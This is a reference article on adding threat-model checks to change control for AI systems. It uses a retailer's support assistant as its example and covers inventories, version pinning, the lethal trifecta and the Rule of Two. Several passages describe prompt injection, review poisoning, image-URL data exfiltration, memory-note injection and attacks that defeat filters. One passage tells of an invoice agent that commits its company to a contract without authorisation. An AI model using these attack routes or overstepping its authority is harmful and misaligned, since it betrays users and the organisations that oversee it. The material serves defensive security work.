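# Adding threat-model checks to change control for AI systems: tools, models and data sources

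## Threat modelling, change control and the parts of an AI system

A threat model is a written account of what a system is, what could go wrong with it through attack or misbehaviour, what its owners do about that, and whether those measures are enough. Threat modelling is the practice of producing one. Change control is the process by which an organisation requests, assesses, approves, releases and records changes to its systems. Both practices developed around conventional software, and an organisation can run them for years in different departments. That separation is riskier for AI systems because their owners keep connecting tools, moving to new models and adding data, and any of these changes can break an assumption in a threat model that nobody has reviewed since launch.

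Suppose a retailer uses an AI assistant to help answer support tickets about problems such as late parcels and broken kettles. The retailer's software fetches the order record for each ticket and passes both to a language model, which drafts a reply. A member of staff reads the draft, corrects it and sends it. The retailer now faces three proposed changes. The support team wants a tool that lets the assistant issue refunds and send replies, which staff do today. The retailer has to move to a newer model because the supplier is about to retire the current one. The product team wants to connect a feed of public product reviews, so that a draft can mention that other buyers had the same problem.

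### Four questions

*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) reduces threat modelling to four questions and warns against rewording them. Adam Shostack, a consultant who once led work on Microsoft's threat-modelling tool, arrived at the wording between 2006 and 2014.

The first question is "What are we working on?", and the team answers by describing the system, often with a sketch on a whiteboard. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" brings in everything the team finished long ago, and the team then keeps reopening old decisions. This wording matters for change control because it lets the team write a short threat model that covers only what one proposed change alters (a change threat model) and compare it with the current threat model of the whole system (the baseline threat model).

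The next question is "What can go wrong?" It is deliberately loosely worded so that an executive and an engineer can both answer it without first agreeing on what counts as a threat. At the retailer, a draft might quote another customer's address or promise a refund that the returns policy forbids.

A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing a risk, removing it, accepting it, passing it to someone else or dropping the feature. Shostack counts threat modelling as finished once the team has found the problems and is tracking them, because including the repair work makes the practice look like more work than it is. This definition suits a team with a backlog, but it suits a change request less well because the change may go live next week, and whoever approves it needs to know whether the fix comes before or after the release.

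"Did we do a good job?" covers whether the work was both effective and efficient. Shostack's colleagues on the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a joint statement by practitioners, ask whether the job was "good enough". He objects that this draws attention away from the long view. "Good enough" is probably the right standard for a check that has to fit inside a change request, with the long view left to the baseline.

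A data-flow diagram helps describe the system by showing its processes, its data stores, the outside parties that deal with it and the data that moves between them. Microsoft tells its readers to identify these same elements. The diagram can also mark trust boundaries, which are points where data or commands pass between parties that the owner trusts to different degrees. The retailer has one between the public ticket form and its own software, and another between the model's draft and the person who sends it.

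STRIDE is a memory aid for finding what can go wrong. Kohnfelder and Garg introduced it in *The threats to our products* (1999) as the model that all Microsoft product teams should use at the design stage. Each letter stands for a kind of threat, and each threat violates one of the security properties that Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* defines.

| Threat | Property under attack | Example at the retailer |
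|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | Authentication | A stranger writes a ticket in a real customer's name |
| Tampering: changing something without the right to | Integrity | Someone alters the delivery address in an order record |
| Repudiation: denying an action afterwards | Nonrepudiation | An employee denies having sent a reply, and no log settles it |
| Information disclosure: seeing what one should not | Confidentiality | A draft contains another customer's address |
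| Denial of service: putting a system out of action | Availability | A flood of junk tickets stops the drafting |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers one should not have | Authorisation | A customer gets into the staff screen and approves a refund |

The STRIDE categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that they are not a rigorous classification, since someone who gains extra privileges can then use them to tamper with data. Shostack wrote a book around STRIDE but holds that people should be able to model threats without knowing it.

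### An ordinary change, from request to review

Suppose the retailer wants to upgrade the software that runs its order database, a change that doesn't involve AI. The US standards institute NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2021) divides the work into nine steps. First, an engineer requests the change and the help desk records it. Someone then checks whether the retailer has already exempted or cleared changes of this type.

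If it has not, an analyst studies the security impact by sketching how the new version will fit into the system, searching public lists of known vulnerabilities, estimating how likely an attacker is to use one and how much damage would follow, and checking whether the upgrade disturbs existing protections. Engineers then test the upgrade, which either confirms the analysis or reveals something it missed. The approver approves the upgrade, rejects it, or approves it with extra safeguards. Staff with the right permissions release the new version and update the system's documents. The request closes only after somebody verifies that the new version was installed correctly.

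NIST treats the impact analysis as the most important part of change control. An orderly process has other benefits, such as efficiency, but it improves security only when someone evaluates each change for its security impact. CSF Tools' *CM-3* gives the matching rule from NIST's catalogue of controls, which requires reviewers to consider that analysis explicitly when deciding whether to approve a change. NIST also calls for repeating the analysis during building and after release, because it may be unclear at the time of the request how engineers will implement the change.

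Few organisations could afford all nine steps for every small adjustment, so they sort changes into classes. The usual names come from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, and Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's guide to its own process, explains them briefly:

- A standard change is routine, low in risk and well documented. The organisation has authorised the type in advance and does not assess each instance afresh. Atlassian's *ITSM for high-velocity teams* gives the example of replacing a failing router with an identical working one.
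- A normal change needs scheduling, assessment and authorisation, with more assessment where the risk is higher. The class is wide, and Atlassian puts a move between data centres at its high-risk end.
- An emergency change has to go in as soon as possible, to end a major incident or close a serious security hole. Staff speed up the assessment and approval, then complete the documentation and a full review afterwards.

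ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained* reports that Version 5 kept the ITIL 4 practice guides unchanged and that updates are due in the second half of 2026, so some terms may change.

A standard change, also called a pre-approved change, is a type of change that the organisation has approved in advance, provided each instance stays within written limits. NIST distinguishes pre-approved changes, which engineers still test and document, from exempt changes, which never enter the change control process.

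Normal changes with higher stakes have traditionally gone to a change advisory board, a group outside the delivery team that meets to review and approve changes. NIST's catalogue, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, lists these boards alongside configuration control boards and gives both the same job. NIST (2011), an edition of the configuration guide that has since been replaced, describes the control board as a gatekeeper. Its members weigh how a change would affect the system's functions, its security and the organisation's mission, and a charter sets the quorum and the possible decisions (approved, not approved or on hold). According to the glossary of the University of Houston's *IT Change Management Committee (CMC)*, the board there meets weekly, its membership depends on the change, and it approves changes of medium to high priority, risk or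 impact.

Many changes don't need to go to a change advisory board. ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* calls the belief that they all do a common misconception about the older ITIL. Under ITIL 4, a "change authority" decides whether to approve a change. This may be a colleague who reviews the work, a delegated team or an automated check. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* uses research evidence to argue for moving detailed review away from boards.

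### The parts of an AI system

The model is the trained program that takes in text, and sometimes images or sound, and produces a response. At the retailer, it turns a ticket and an order record into a draft. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the owner gives the model with every input, such as to keep to the returns policy and never quote a customer's card details.

A data source is any body of text or records that reaches the model through retrieval, memory or training. The retailer has two, the tickets and the order records, and the reviews would be a third. A tool is a function or service that the model can call to fetch information or to act, such as the proposed refund function. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. If the retailer's payment company offered refunds through an MCP server, the retailer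 could connect its model to that server without writing a custom integration.

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools. The current assistant is not an agent, because ordinary software fetches the record and a person sends the reply. Adding the refund tool would make it one.

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. A customer might complain about a kettle, then add a line telling the assistant to ignore the returns policy and offer a full refund. Data poisoning means planting material in training or retrieval data to change what a model does. A rival could post fifty false reviews saying the kettles melt, and the assistant might repeat the claim to buyers. The two attacks overlap because a planted review can also contain an instruction.

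Both attacks exploit the way models handle text. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that conventional software treats untrusted input as data, while an AI system receives conversation and instructions in a single stream and may interpret any of it as a command. The retailer's order database will only store the sentence "refund this customer in full", but the model that drafts the replies might act on it.

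### Why the two practices belong together

A threat model describes a system on one date. The retailer's baseline may have been accurate at launch, but the document will not change when the system does. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* describes the work as an ongoing engineering habit, not a one-time checklist, and Microsoft's guide to AI risk tells teams to review it often. "Often" is hard to schedule. A change request is a better trigger because somebody already knows at that point that the system is about to stop matching its description. Some standards also require a fresh review after a change.

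Change control also has a gap, which threat modelling can fill. NIST lists database content updates among the changes that organisations typically exempt from control. That is sensible for the order database, where a new row changes what the software displays but not its instructions. But the assistant's model can follow instructions in a new row, so new data can alter its behaviour much as new code would. The same exemptions appear in the 2011 edition, which was published long before anyone ran assistants of this kind. A retailer that applied the list literally could log the reviews feed as a content update and never analyse it.

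The comparison with code has limits. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, which Microsoft calls nondeterminism, so a model that doesn't follow a planted instruction in testing may follow it a week later. Passing one test is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. The retailer also couldn't send every review through change control, just as it doesn't send every ticket. It is more sensible to control the source: who can write to it, where its text ends up, and what the model can do at that point.

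Adding threat modelling to change control requires little new process, because NIST's impact analysis already closely matches Shostack's questions. The analyst starts by understanding the change, which establishes what the team is working on. Searching for vulnerabilities and estimating risk address what can go wrong, and choosing whether to accept a risk, reduce it or refuse the change addresses what to do about it. Verification after release checks whether the team did a good job. An organisation can include a change threat model in the impact analysis and make it a gate, so that a change cannot proceed until someone has answered set questions.

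The retailer's baseline relies heavily on a single protection, a person who reads every draft. The refund tool could remove this check. The newer model keeps it, but may respond differently to a planted instruction, and the retailer's old test results are for a model it no longer uses. The reviews feed lets an attacker reach more people. A customer who hides an instruction in a ticket mostly affects the reply to that ticket, whereas one planted review could turn up in drafts to hundreds of other people.

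Practitioners disagree about how narrowly to look. Shostack acknowledges that some fear threats that appear only when parts combine, but he argues that as analyses widen, a smaller share of their findings can be acted on. Microsoft reports that many teams see AI systems fail in the gaps between components more than at their obvious boundaries, though it gives no figures. The retailer's proposals partly support the worry. Alone, the feed can put misleading text into a draft, and the refund tool can pay out on a dishonest ticket. With both in place, a stranger's review could influence a payment on somebody else's order. Reviewers would miss this threat if they compared each change threat model with the baseline from before either proposal. The team reviewing the later change has to use a baseline that already includes the earlier one.

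## Noticing that an AI system has changed

Change control starts when somebody files a request, so it misses any change made without one. An engineer might edit the system prompt because a customer complained about the assistant's tone, or the supplier might replace the model overnight. Either way, the next reviewer will compare a proposal with an outdated baseline.

To catch such changes, the retailer keeps an inventory of the assistant's parts and records an identifier for each. It checks those identifiers against the running system on a schedule. When something differs, the retailer opens a change record, which goes through the same process as any other request even if the change is already live.

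### The inventory

Most IT departments already keep an inventory. The version of NIST's catalogue in FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, a page from the US programme that clears cloud services for government use, requires one that accurately reflects the system and includes every component. A conventional inventory of the support assistant might list a web application, a server and a database, but leave out the system prompt, which does more than any of them to determine what a draft promises a customer. A fuller inventory could look like this:

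| Part | What runs today | Identifier to record | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's hosted model | Exact version name | The supplier, or engineers who choose another name |
| System prompt | Returns policy, tone, ban on quoting card details | Hash of the full text | Engineers with access to the prompt |
| Tool descriptions and permissions | None yet; the refund tool would be the first | Hash of each description, list of permitted actions and limits | The retailer, or the payment company if it hosts the tool |
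| Data sources | Tickets and order records | Connection settings and list of writers | Anyone can write a ticket; staff and the shop's software write order records |
| Filters | A rule that blocks drafts containing card numbers | Hash of the rule | Engineers |
| Network access | The model supplier and the order database | Hash of the list of permitted destinations | The network team |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text or file. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, so the retailer can check whether a long prompt has changed by comparing its old and new hashes. Hashing the tickets would be pointless because new ones arrive every few minutes, so for each data source the inventory records who can write to it.

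Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a similar inventory for agents at financial institutions. Each agent has a configuration file that lists its model, its supplier, its tools, the other agents it depends on and a hash of its system prompt. Software scans these files on a fixed schedule and whenever someone edits one. An agent without a validated entry cannot run.

### Comparing the inventory with the running system

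How often to check for changes depends on how much harm an unnoticed change could do before the next check. For the riskiest agents, Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest checking the prompt's hash on every call and the supplier's model version every hour. They suggest running both checks daily for the middle tier and weekly for the lowest. They chose these defaults without testing whether other intervals would work as well.

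When a comparison finds a difference, the retailer first looks for an approved change that explains it. If it finds one, the inventory only needs updating. If not, the retailer opens a record with the old and new identifiers and the time of discovery, then decides whether to restore the previous version, if it has kept it, while it investigates.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes two optional additions to its change-control rule that fit this step. CM-3(7) calls for periodic reviews to check for unauthorised changes. CM-3(5) calls for an automatic response to them, which could be an alert or a halt to selected functions or the whole system. FedRAMP's baselines include neither. FedRAMP does require its two stricter classes of service to detect unauthorised components automatically, but rewriting a prompt changes an existing component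 rather than adding a new one. An organisation can bring the prompt under its existing checks by classifying it as a configuration setting, since FedRAMP requires every class to monitor changes to those settings.

For the support assistant, any of these events should open a change record:

- Someone selects a different model, or changes settings such as the maximum length of a reply.
- Someone edits the system prompt, however slightly.
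- Someone adds a tool, or changes a tool's description, permissions or spending limit.
- Someone connects a data source, or lets new people write to an existing one.
- Someone loosens, replaces or switches off a filter.
- The assistant gains access to a new network destination.
- Staff stop checking something that they used to check, such as drafts about small refunds.
- A supplier announces an update or a retirement date.
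- A scheduled comparison finds a difference that no approved change explains.

Opening a record doesn't commit anyone to a long review. Reviewing a spelling correction in the prompt might take two minutes, but the retailer can't know that the edit only corrected spelling until somebody checks it.

### Changes that suppliers make

The retailer can stop its own engineers from releasing a change before approval, but it has much less control over suppliers. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that a supplier can alter a model, its safety training or an external collection of documents on its own timetable, without any of this counting as a change event at the institution that uses it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has also pointed to third-party changes that firms did not track.

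A model name can hide such a change. Suppliers may offer a general name that always points to their current version and a dated name that stays with one version. If the retailer's software uses the general name, the model can change while the code, prompt and configuration file stay the same.

Remote tools create a similar problem. A model reads each tool's description to decide when and how to use it, so the description works much like part of the prompt. If the payment company hosts the refund tool, it can rewrite that description without changing anything in the retailer's system, and an attacker who gains control of the description can plant instructions there. The retailer can store the description it approved, compare it with the one it receives at each connection, and refuse the tool if they differ.

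Version pinning means fixing a component to one identified version so that it cannot change unnoticed. For a hosted model, this usually means using the dated name. Pinning lets the retailer schedule changes that would otherwise come as a surprise from the supplier, with time to test the new version beside the old one. However, a pinned component doesn't receive improvements or security fixes until someone updates it, and a pinned model works only until the supplier retires it, which is why the retailer now has to upgrade.

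Pinning and hashing both have limits. An organisation that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines can hash the files and compare the result with the developer's published value. The retailer never holds the files, so it has to trust the supplier that a version name still refers to the same model. The supplier might also change a safety filter around the model without changing the name. Similarly, the code behind a remote tool can start doing something else while the tool's description stays the same. A hash mismatch also does not show how much a change matters, because a new comma and a deleted returns policy both produce one.

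The retailer can cover part of this gap by monitoring the assistant's behaviour. It could run forty old tickets through the assistant every night and check whether the drafts break the returns policy more often than before. One odd draft is weak evidence of a change, since the model's output varies between runs.

Narayanan and Nagaraj describe a statistical version of this check. They convert the written reasoning from each of an agent's approved test runs into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and average the vectors into a "Golden Path". They then average the agent's latest 100 live runs in the same way and calculate drift as D = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two averages, so drift is 0 when both point in the same direction. Drift above a set threshold sends the agent to a human reviewer, and drift above 1.5 times the threshold takes it out of service.

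That threshold is more reliable when it is set using random samples of the same sizes as those in the live check. Splitting the approved runs in half and measuring how far apart the halves usually fall sets it too low. For the riskiest agents, this method compares two averages of 250 runs each, whereas the live check compares an average of 500 with an average of only 100. The smaller live sample varies more, so healthy agents keep crossing the threshold. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, about 90 per cent of healthy top-tier agents did so, against an intended 5 per cent. Matching the sample sizes brought the false alarms back under control. The simulation used artificial vectors and no real language model, and Narayanan and Nagaraj accept that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its output. The check can show that something has shifted, but a stable result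 doesn't prove that the model is unchanged.

### The Grok prompt change of May 2025

Prompts are easy to leave out of an inventory because they look like wording, which people don't usually put through change control. But a prompt edit can change how a system behaves. According to xAI's statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of its Grok chatbot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok then produced responses about "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI said violated its internal policies.

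xAI already had a gate for such edits. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that someone had circumvented the code review process for prompt changes. It wasn't the first time, either: The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had blamed an unauthorised prompt modification for an incident in February as well. The company did not name the person responsible, and the public account of what happened is its own.

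If that account is right, a model version number would not have revealed the change, because the edit was to the prompt. Stricter review alone would not have been enough either, since review can only stop changes that go through it. A scheduled comparison between the approved prompt and the running one detects edits that bypass review, provided that the person who can edit the prompt cannot also edit the stored hash or switch off the alert.

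xAI promised a more rigorous review process and round-the-clock monitoring for anomalies, as Gonzales reported for the technology site eWeek. It also published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Publication lets outsiders see what the approved prompt contains, but they still have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

### What ETSI requires

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard, also known as EN 304 223, from one of Europe's official standards bodies. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any standards that conflict with it. In such documents "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so an organisation can ignore a "should" and still claim to meet the standard. The provisions closest to change control use both:

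| Provision | Force | Addressed to | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1.1 | Shall | Developers and System Operators | Use threat modelling and risk management to address the security risks of a new or updated setting or configuration option, at any stage of the AI lifecycle |
| 5.1.2-4 | Shall | Developers and System Operators | Assess the AI-specific security risks of any external component and carry out due diligence |
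| 5.1.2-6 | Shall | Developers and System Operators | Give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs, and assess their risks |
| 5.2.3-3 | Shall | Developers and System Operators | Re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use |
| 5.2.4-3 | Should | Developers | Keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works |
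| 5.4.1-2 | Should | Developers | Treat a major system update as a new version of a model, and repeat the security testing |

ETSI defines a Developer as an organisation that creates or adapts a model or system, and a System Operator as one that deploys and maintains it. The retailer deploys the assistant and also wrote the prompt and the software around the supplier's model, so it probably counts as both, and all six rows should apply to it.

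ETSI only recommends logging prompt changes, but under another provision, 5.1.2-3, Developers "shall" keep an audit trail of how they manage models, datasets and prompts over their lifetime. That would be hard to do without recording prompt changes in some form. The inventory and version control are also compulsory. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that Developers help operators evaluate model changes, for example by offering previews and fixed versions of their interfaces.

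Provision 5.1.3-1.1 applies at any stage, but ETSI defines threat modelling as a process for finding and addressing threats to a system "during its design and development phases". A team could take that definition to mean that the work ends at launch. The provision is a better guide to the team's duties because it is a specific requirement rather than a glossary entry. However, it refers to settings and configuration options, and a model that changes while keeping the same name doesn't obviously fit either term. The duty to re-run evaluations comes closer to covering this case, but an operator can only act on it after noticing the change.

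System Operators also have to tell users before they update a model. An operator that uses a general model name may learn of an update too late to tell users beforehand, which is another reason to pin the model version.

### NIST's controls and the delayed AI overlays

Under CM-3, NIST's control on configuration change, each organisation decides which types of change to cover. Reviewers must consider the impact analysis for those changes, and the organisation must record each decision, keep records of the changes and monitor change activity. NIST's discussion of the control also includes unscheduled and unauthorised changes, so a prompt edit that bypassed review still falls under CM-3 if the organisation has chosen to cover prompts.

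CM-4 requires the organisation to analyse the impact of a change before making it. The analysis covers security and privacy, including the effects on supply-chain partners. An organisation that leaves a hosted model unpinned may be unable to meet this requirement, because the change arrives before anyone can analyse it.

Neither control mentions prompts or models. NIST plans to add such details through overlays, which adapt the general catalogue to a particular kind of system. The project's page is *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026). The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it because an executive order of 29 September required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The renaming did not change any document NIST had already issued.

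In January, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline that covers only predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts machine failures. Its draft guidance on CM-4 warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter such a model's behaviour, and extends the impact analysis to machine-learning software and the data pipeline. CM-3 appears only on a list of controls that NIST might add. NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June, but in late October the project page still had nothing newer than the January outline.

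A later volume on generative AI would cover the support assistant, and the refund tool would make another volume, on agents, apply as well. NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Until then, an organisation can apply CM-3 and CM-4 as they stand and add the AI-specific parts to its own list of controlled changes.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

In the EU, a change can alter who is legally responsible for a system. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on the provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk system or puts its name on one. datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that a company that only uses such a system can take on the provider's duties if it makes a "substantial modification". The text adopted in 2024 defines this as a change after release that the provider's original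 assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Answering kettle complaints is unlikely to count as high-risk, but screening job applicants does. If the retailer's personnel department bought a screening system and connected it to a new data source, somebody would need to check whether the provider had planned for that. One question on the change record is enough to prompt the check: is this system high-risk, and does the provider's documentation cover the change?

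The Act's duties for its main list of high-risk uses, known as Annex III, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, changed the timetable. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for those uses, and the date for high-risk AI in products that fall under EU safety law is 2 August 2028. The meaning of "substantial modification" is still unsettled, and an undated list on IPEX, an information exchange for the EU's parliaments, shows guidelines on it as still in preparation. An organisation that starts keeping change records now will at least have the history it needs when the guidelines appear.

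### Suspending an agent when its model changes

Narayanan and Nagaraj's July 2026 proposal requires an institution to suspend an agent immediately when a supplier changes the agent's underlying model. The institution then discards the agent's Golden Path and stored live runs and repeats the full validation, which the agent must pass before returning to work. The proposal allows no waivers for agents in the two riskier of its three tiers.

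The tier depends on a score, R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T. I is the possible harm, rated from 1 to 10, A is the agent's independence from human oversight, rated from 1 to 5, and T is the total weight of its tools, capped at 20. Tier 2 starts at 15.2 and Tier 1 at 28.5. Suppose the retailer rates the refund agent's possible harm at 6 and its independence at 4, because nobody reviews routine refunds. Paying refunds and sending replies are irreversible actions with a weight of 5 each, so T is 10 and the score is 18.4, which puts the agent in Tier 2. If a person had to approve every action, A would fall to 1 and the score to 7.6. The agent would then be in Tier 3, where the ban on waivers doesn't apply.

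The rule keeps an agent's test results matched to the version in use. Without it, a team can keep citing test results from a model it no longer uses, and its drift monitor will compare the new model's reasoning with the old model's. That may cause false alarms or, worse, false confidence. A strict rule also means the team doesn't have to argue about whether to stop a useful service when no harm has yet appeared.

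Revalidation looks like a modest amount of work for the retailer. A Tier 2 validation needs at least 200 sample runs, and people have to read a tenth of them. An institution with many agents on one model would have much more to do. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of a financial firm with 17 agents, four in Tier 1 and six in Tier 2. If those ten all used the same model, one update would suspend them together, and the firm would need 3,200 sample runs and 320 human readings to bring them back. Two of the ten monitor trading limits and report breaches, so suspending them would remove a safeguard. Narayanan and Nagaraj also leave it unclear whether agents that rely on a suspended one must stop too.

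The suspension can also come late. With daily version checks, a Tier 2 agent might pay refunds on an untested model for most of a day, and the checks will miss a model change if the supplier keeps the same version name. No one has shown that the rule works in practice. The simulation made one invented agent fail its test and traced the effect on the others, but it did not include a model change.

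Pinning is the better first defence because it lets the retailer test a new version while the old one keeps working. Suspension makes sense as a fallback for an agent that can act without review and whose model has changed without warning. Even then, the retailer could keep the agent partly running by switching off the refund tool and having staff read and send every draft, as they do today, until the new model passes its tests.

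## Sorting a change by risk and writing its threat model

The retailer now opens a change record for a corrected spelling in the prompt and for a tool that pays refunds. If it reviews both the same way, it either wastes time on the spelling or approves the refund tool too quickly. Whoever receives the records needs a quick way to sort them by risk. Two rules from 2025 offer a start. Both count a few properties of an AI system and treat a system that has all of them as dangerous.

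### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against building an agent that combines three properties:

- It can read private data.
- It takes in untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
- It can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry data out.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against AI systems that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker only needs to plant a request in that content telling the system to fetch the private data and send it on. The theft fails if any of the three properties is missing.

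Data can leave through a web request, an image that loads automatically or a link that somebody clicks, and these routes can be hard to spot. Suppose a planted instruction makes the retailer's assistant add an image to a draft, with the customer's postcode in the image's web address. If the staff screen loads images, opening the draft sends the postcode to whoever runs the server at that address, even if the employee then deletes the draft. The retailer should check for this before it assumes that no data leaves unless a person sends it.

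Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. A supplier can't do that for a customer who assembles the same combination from separate tools, which MCP makes easy. Sometimes a single connection provides the whole combination. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes that leaked it. The customer therefore has to count these capabilities, and a change request is a natural time to do it.

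Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) appeared four months later. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of the rule's three properties within a session. A session ends when the agent restarts with an empty context window (the text a model works from at one time). An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not act on its own, and a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions.

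The name comes from a rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes the 2019 wording, under which programmers may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs |
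| Access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| Effect | Communicating externally | Communicating externally or changing state |
| Main harm | Data theft | Data theft and unwanted actions |
| Remedy | Remove one property | Remove one property, or supervise the agent |

"Changing state" covers any action that alters something, such as editing a record or paying a refund. If the retailer's tool could pay refunds but not send messages, it would count under the Rule of Two but probably not under the trifecta, because a payment is a poor way to leak an address.

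Under either rule, the assistant has two properties today: it reads tickets that anyone can write, and it reads order records. It lacks the third because staff send the replies. Meta classifies an e-mail agent the same way when its user checks each draft. The refund-and-reply tool would add the third property. A stranger could then write a ticket in a real customer's name, ask the assistant to confirm the delivery address, and receive the answer without any employee seeing it.

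Meta also lets an agent change its properties partway through a session. For example, an agent might browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it gains that access. Hostile text from the web could still influence the agent, but the agent could no longer send internal data out.

### What the two rules miss

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's inclusion of "change state" because the trifecta covers only data theft. He objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the access property includes every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as files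 in a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it relies heavily on the word "sensitive". The retailer's engineers might not consider a public help page sensitive, yet an assistant that could edit the page might show every customer a fraudster's telephone number.

*Beyond the lethal trifecta*, a blog post by the security company Blue41, similarly criticizes Willison's original rule for covering only leaks, when agents now also delete files, make payments and run up bills for metered services. The Rule of Two covers more of these actions, but Meta acknowledges that it doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in an answer. Human supervision also fails if the person approves every request without reading it.

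An agent can do damage with no attacker involved. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract. Counting properties would not reveal this problem.

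Meta's limit on sessions leaves another gap when an agent has a memory. Suppose the retailer lets the assistant keep notes about each customer. A hostile ticket in March could leave an instruction in a note, and in a new session in April the assistant would read it as one of the shop's own records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that resetting an agent avoids a whole class of failure. If the assistant keeps notes, the retailer should treat any note based on a ticket as no more trustworthy than the ticket.

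The labels "trusted" and "untrusted" are also too broad. The survey gives the example of a tool that an owner can trust to report the weather but not to write a lasting instruction. Similarly, the retailer can rely on the price in an order record but not on the delivery note beside it, which a customer may have typed. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that the problem is becoming one of judgement. For example, a ticket that asks the shop to send a replacement to a new address contains no hidden command, and it could come from a thief or from an honest customer who has moved house. In the paper's experiments, current classifiers could not detect manipulation that depends on context. The paper proposes judging whether information flows in a way that suits the situation, but cautions that this framework is not a solution.

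Counting properties is still more dependable than relying on a filter to recognise attacks. Willison summarises *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences and adapted their attacks as they went. They got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Removing a property works even when the model fails to recognise an attack. In *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, Willison writes that the route for sending data out is usually the easiest property to remove. The retailer has already removed it by having staff send the replies, provided that its screen doesn't load outside images.

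### Three tests and three routes

The sorting rule below is original to this reference; no standard contains it, and nobody has tested it. It starts with the Rule of Two and adds two tests for changes that leave that rule's count the same.

1. **Does the change complete the dangerous combination?** The answer is yes if the system will now read untrusted text, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change or send something without a person's approval. Text that survives from an earlier session counts as part of the input.
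2. **Does it widen the system's authority, or the set of people who can write what the model reads?** Authority means the actions the system can take, the amounts it can spend, and the records and destinations it can reach.
3. **Does it void evidence on which an earlier approval relied?** That evidence may be a set of test results, or a fact such as "staff read every draft".

The second test is needed because systems with the same count can give an attacker very different opportunities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that wider tool access and more outside data extend the attack surface well beyond any single prompt. OpenAI suggests a useful measure of authority, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something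 else has to make an independent decision. For today's assistant, that is a bad draft on an employee's screen. With the new tool, it would be a paid refund and a sent message for every ticket an attacker submits.

The third test covers changes that add no new power, such as the move to a newer model.

| Change | Completes the combination? | Wider authority or more writers? | Voids earlier evidence? | Route |
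|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund-and-reply tool | Yes, it acts without staff | Yes, it can pay and send | Yes, the old approval assumed that staff read every draft | Joint review |
| Newer model | No | No | Yes, the tests ran on the old model | One reviewer |
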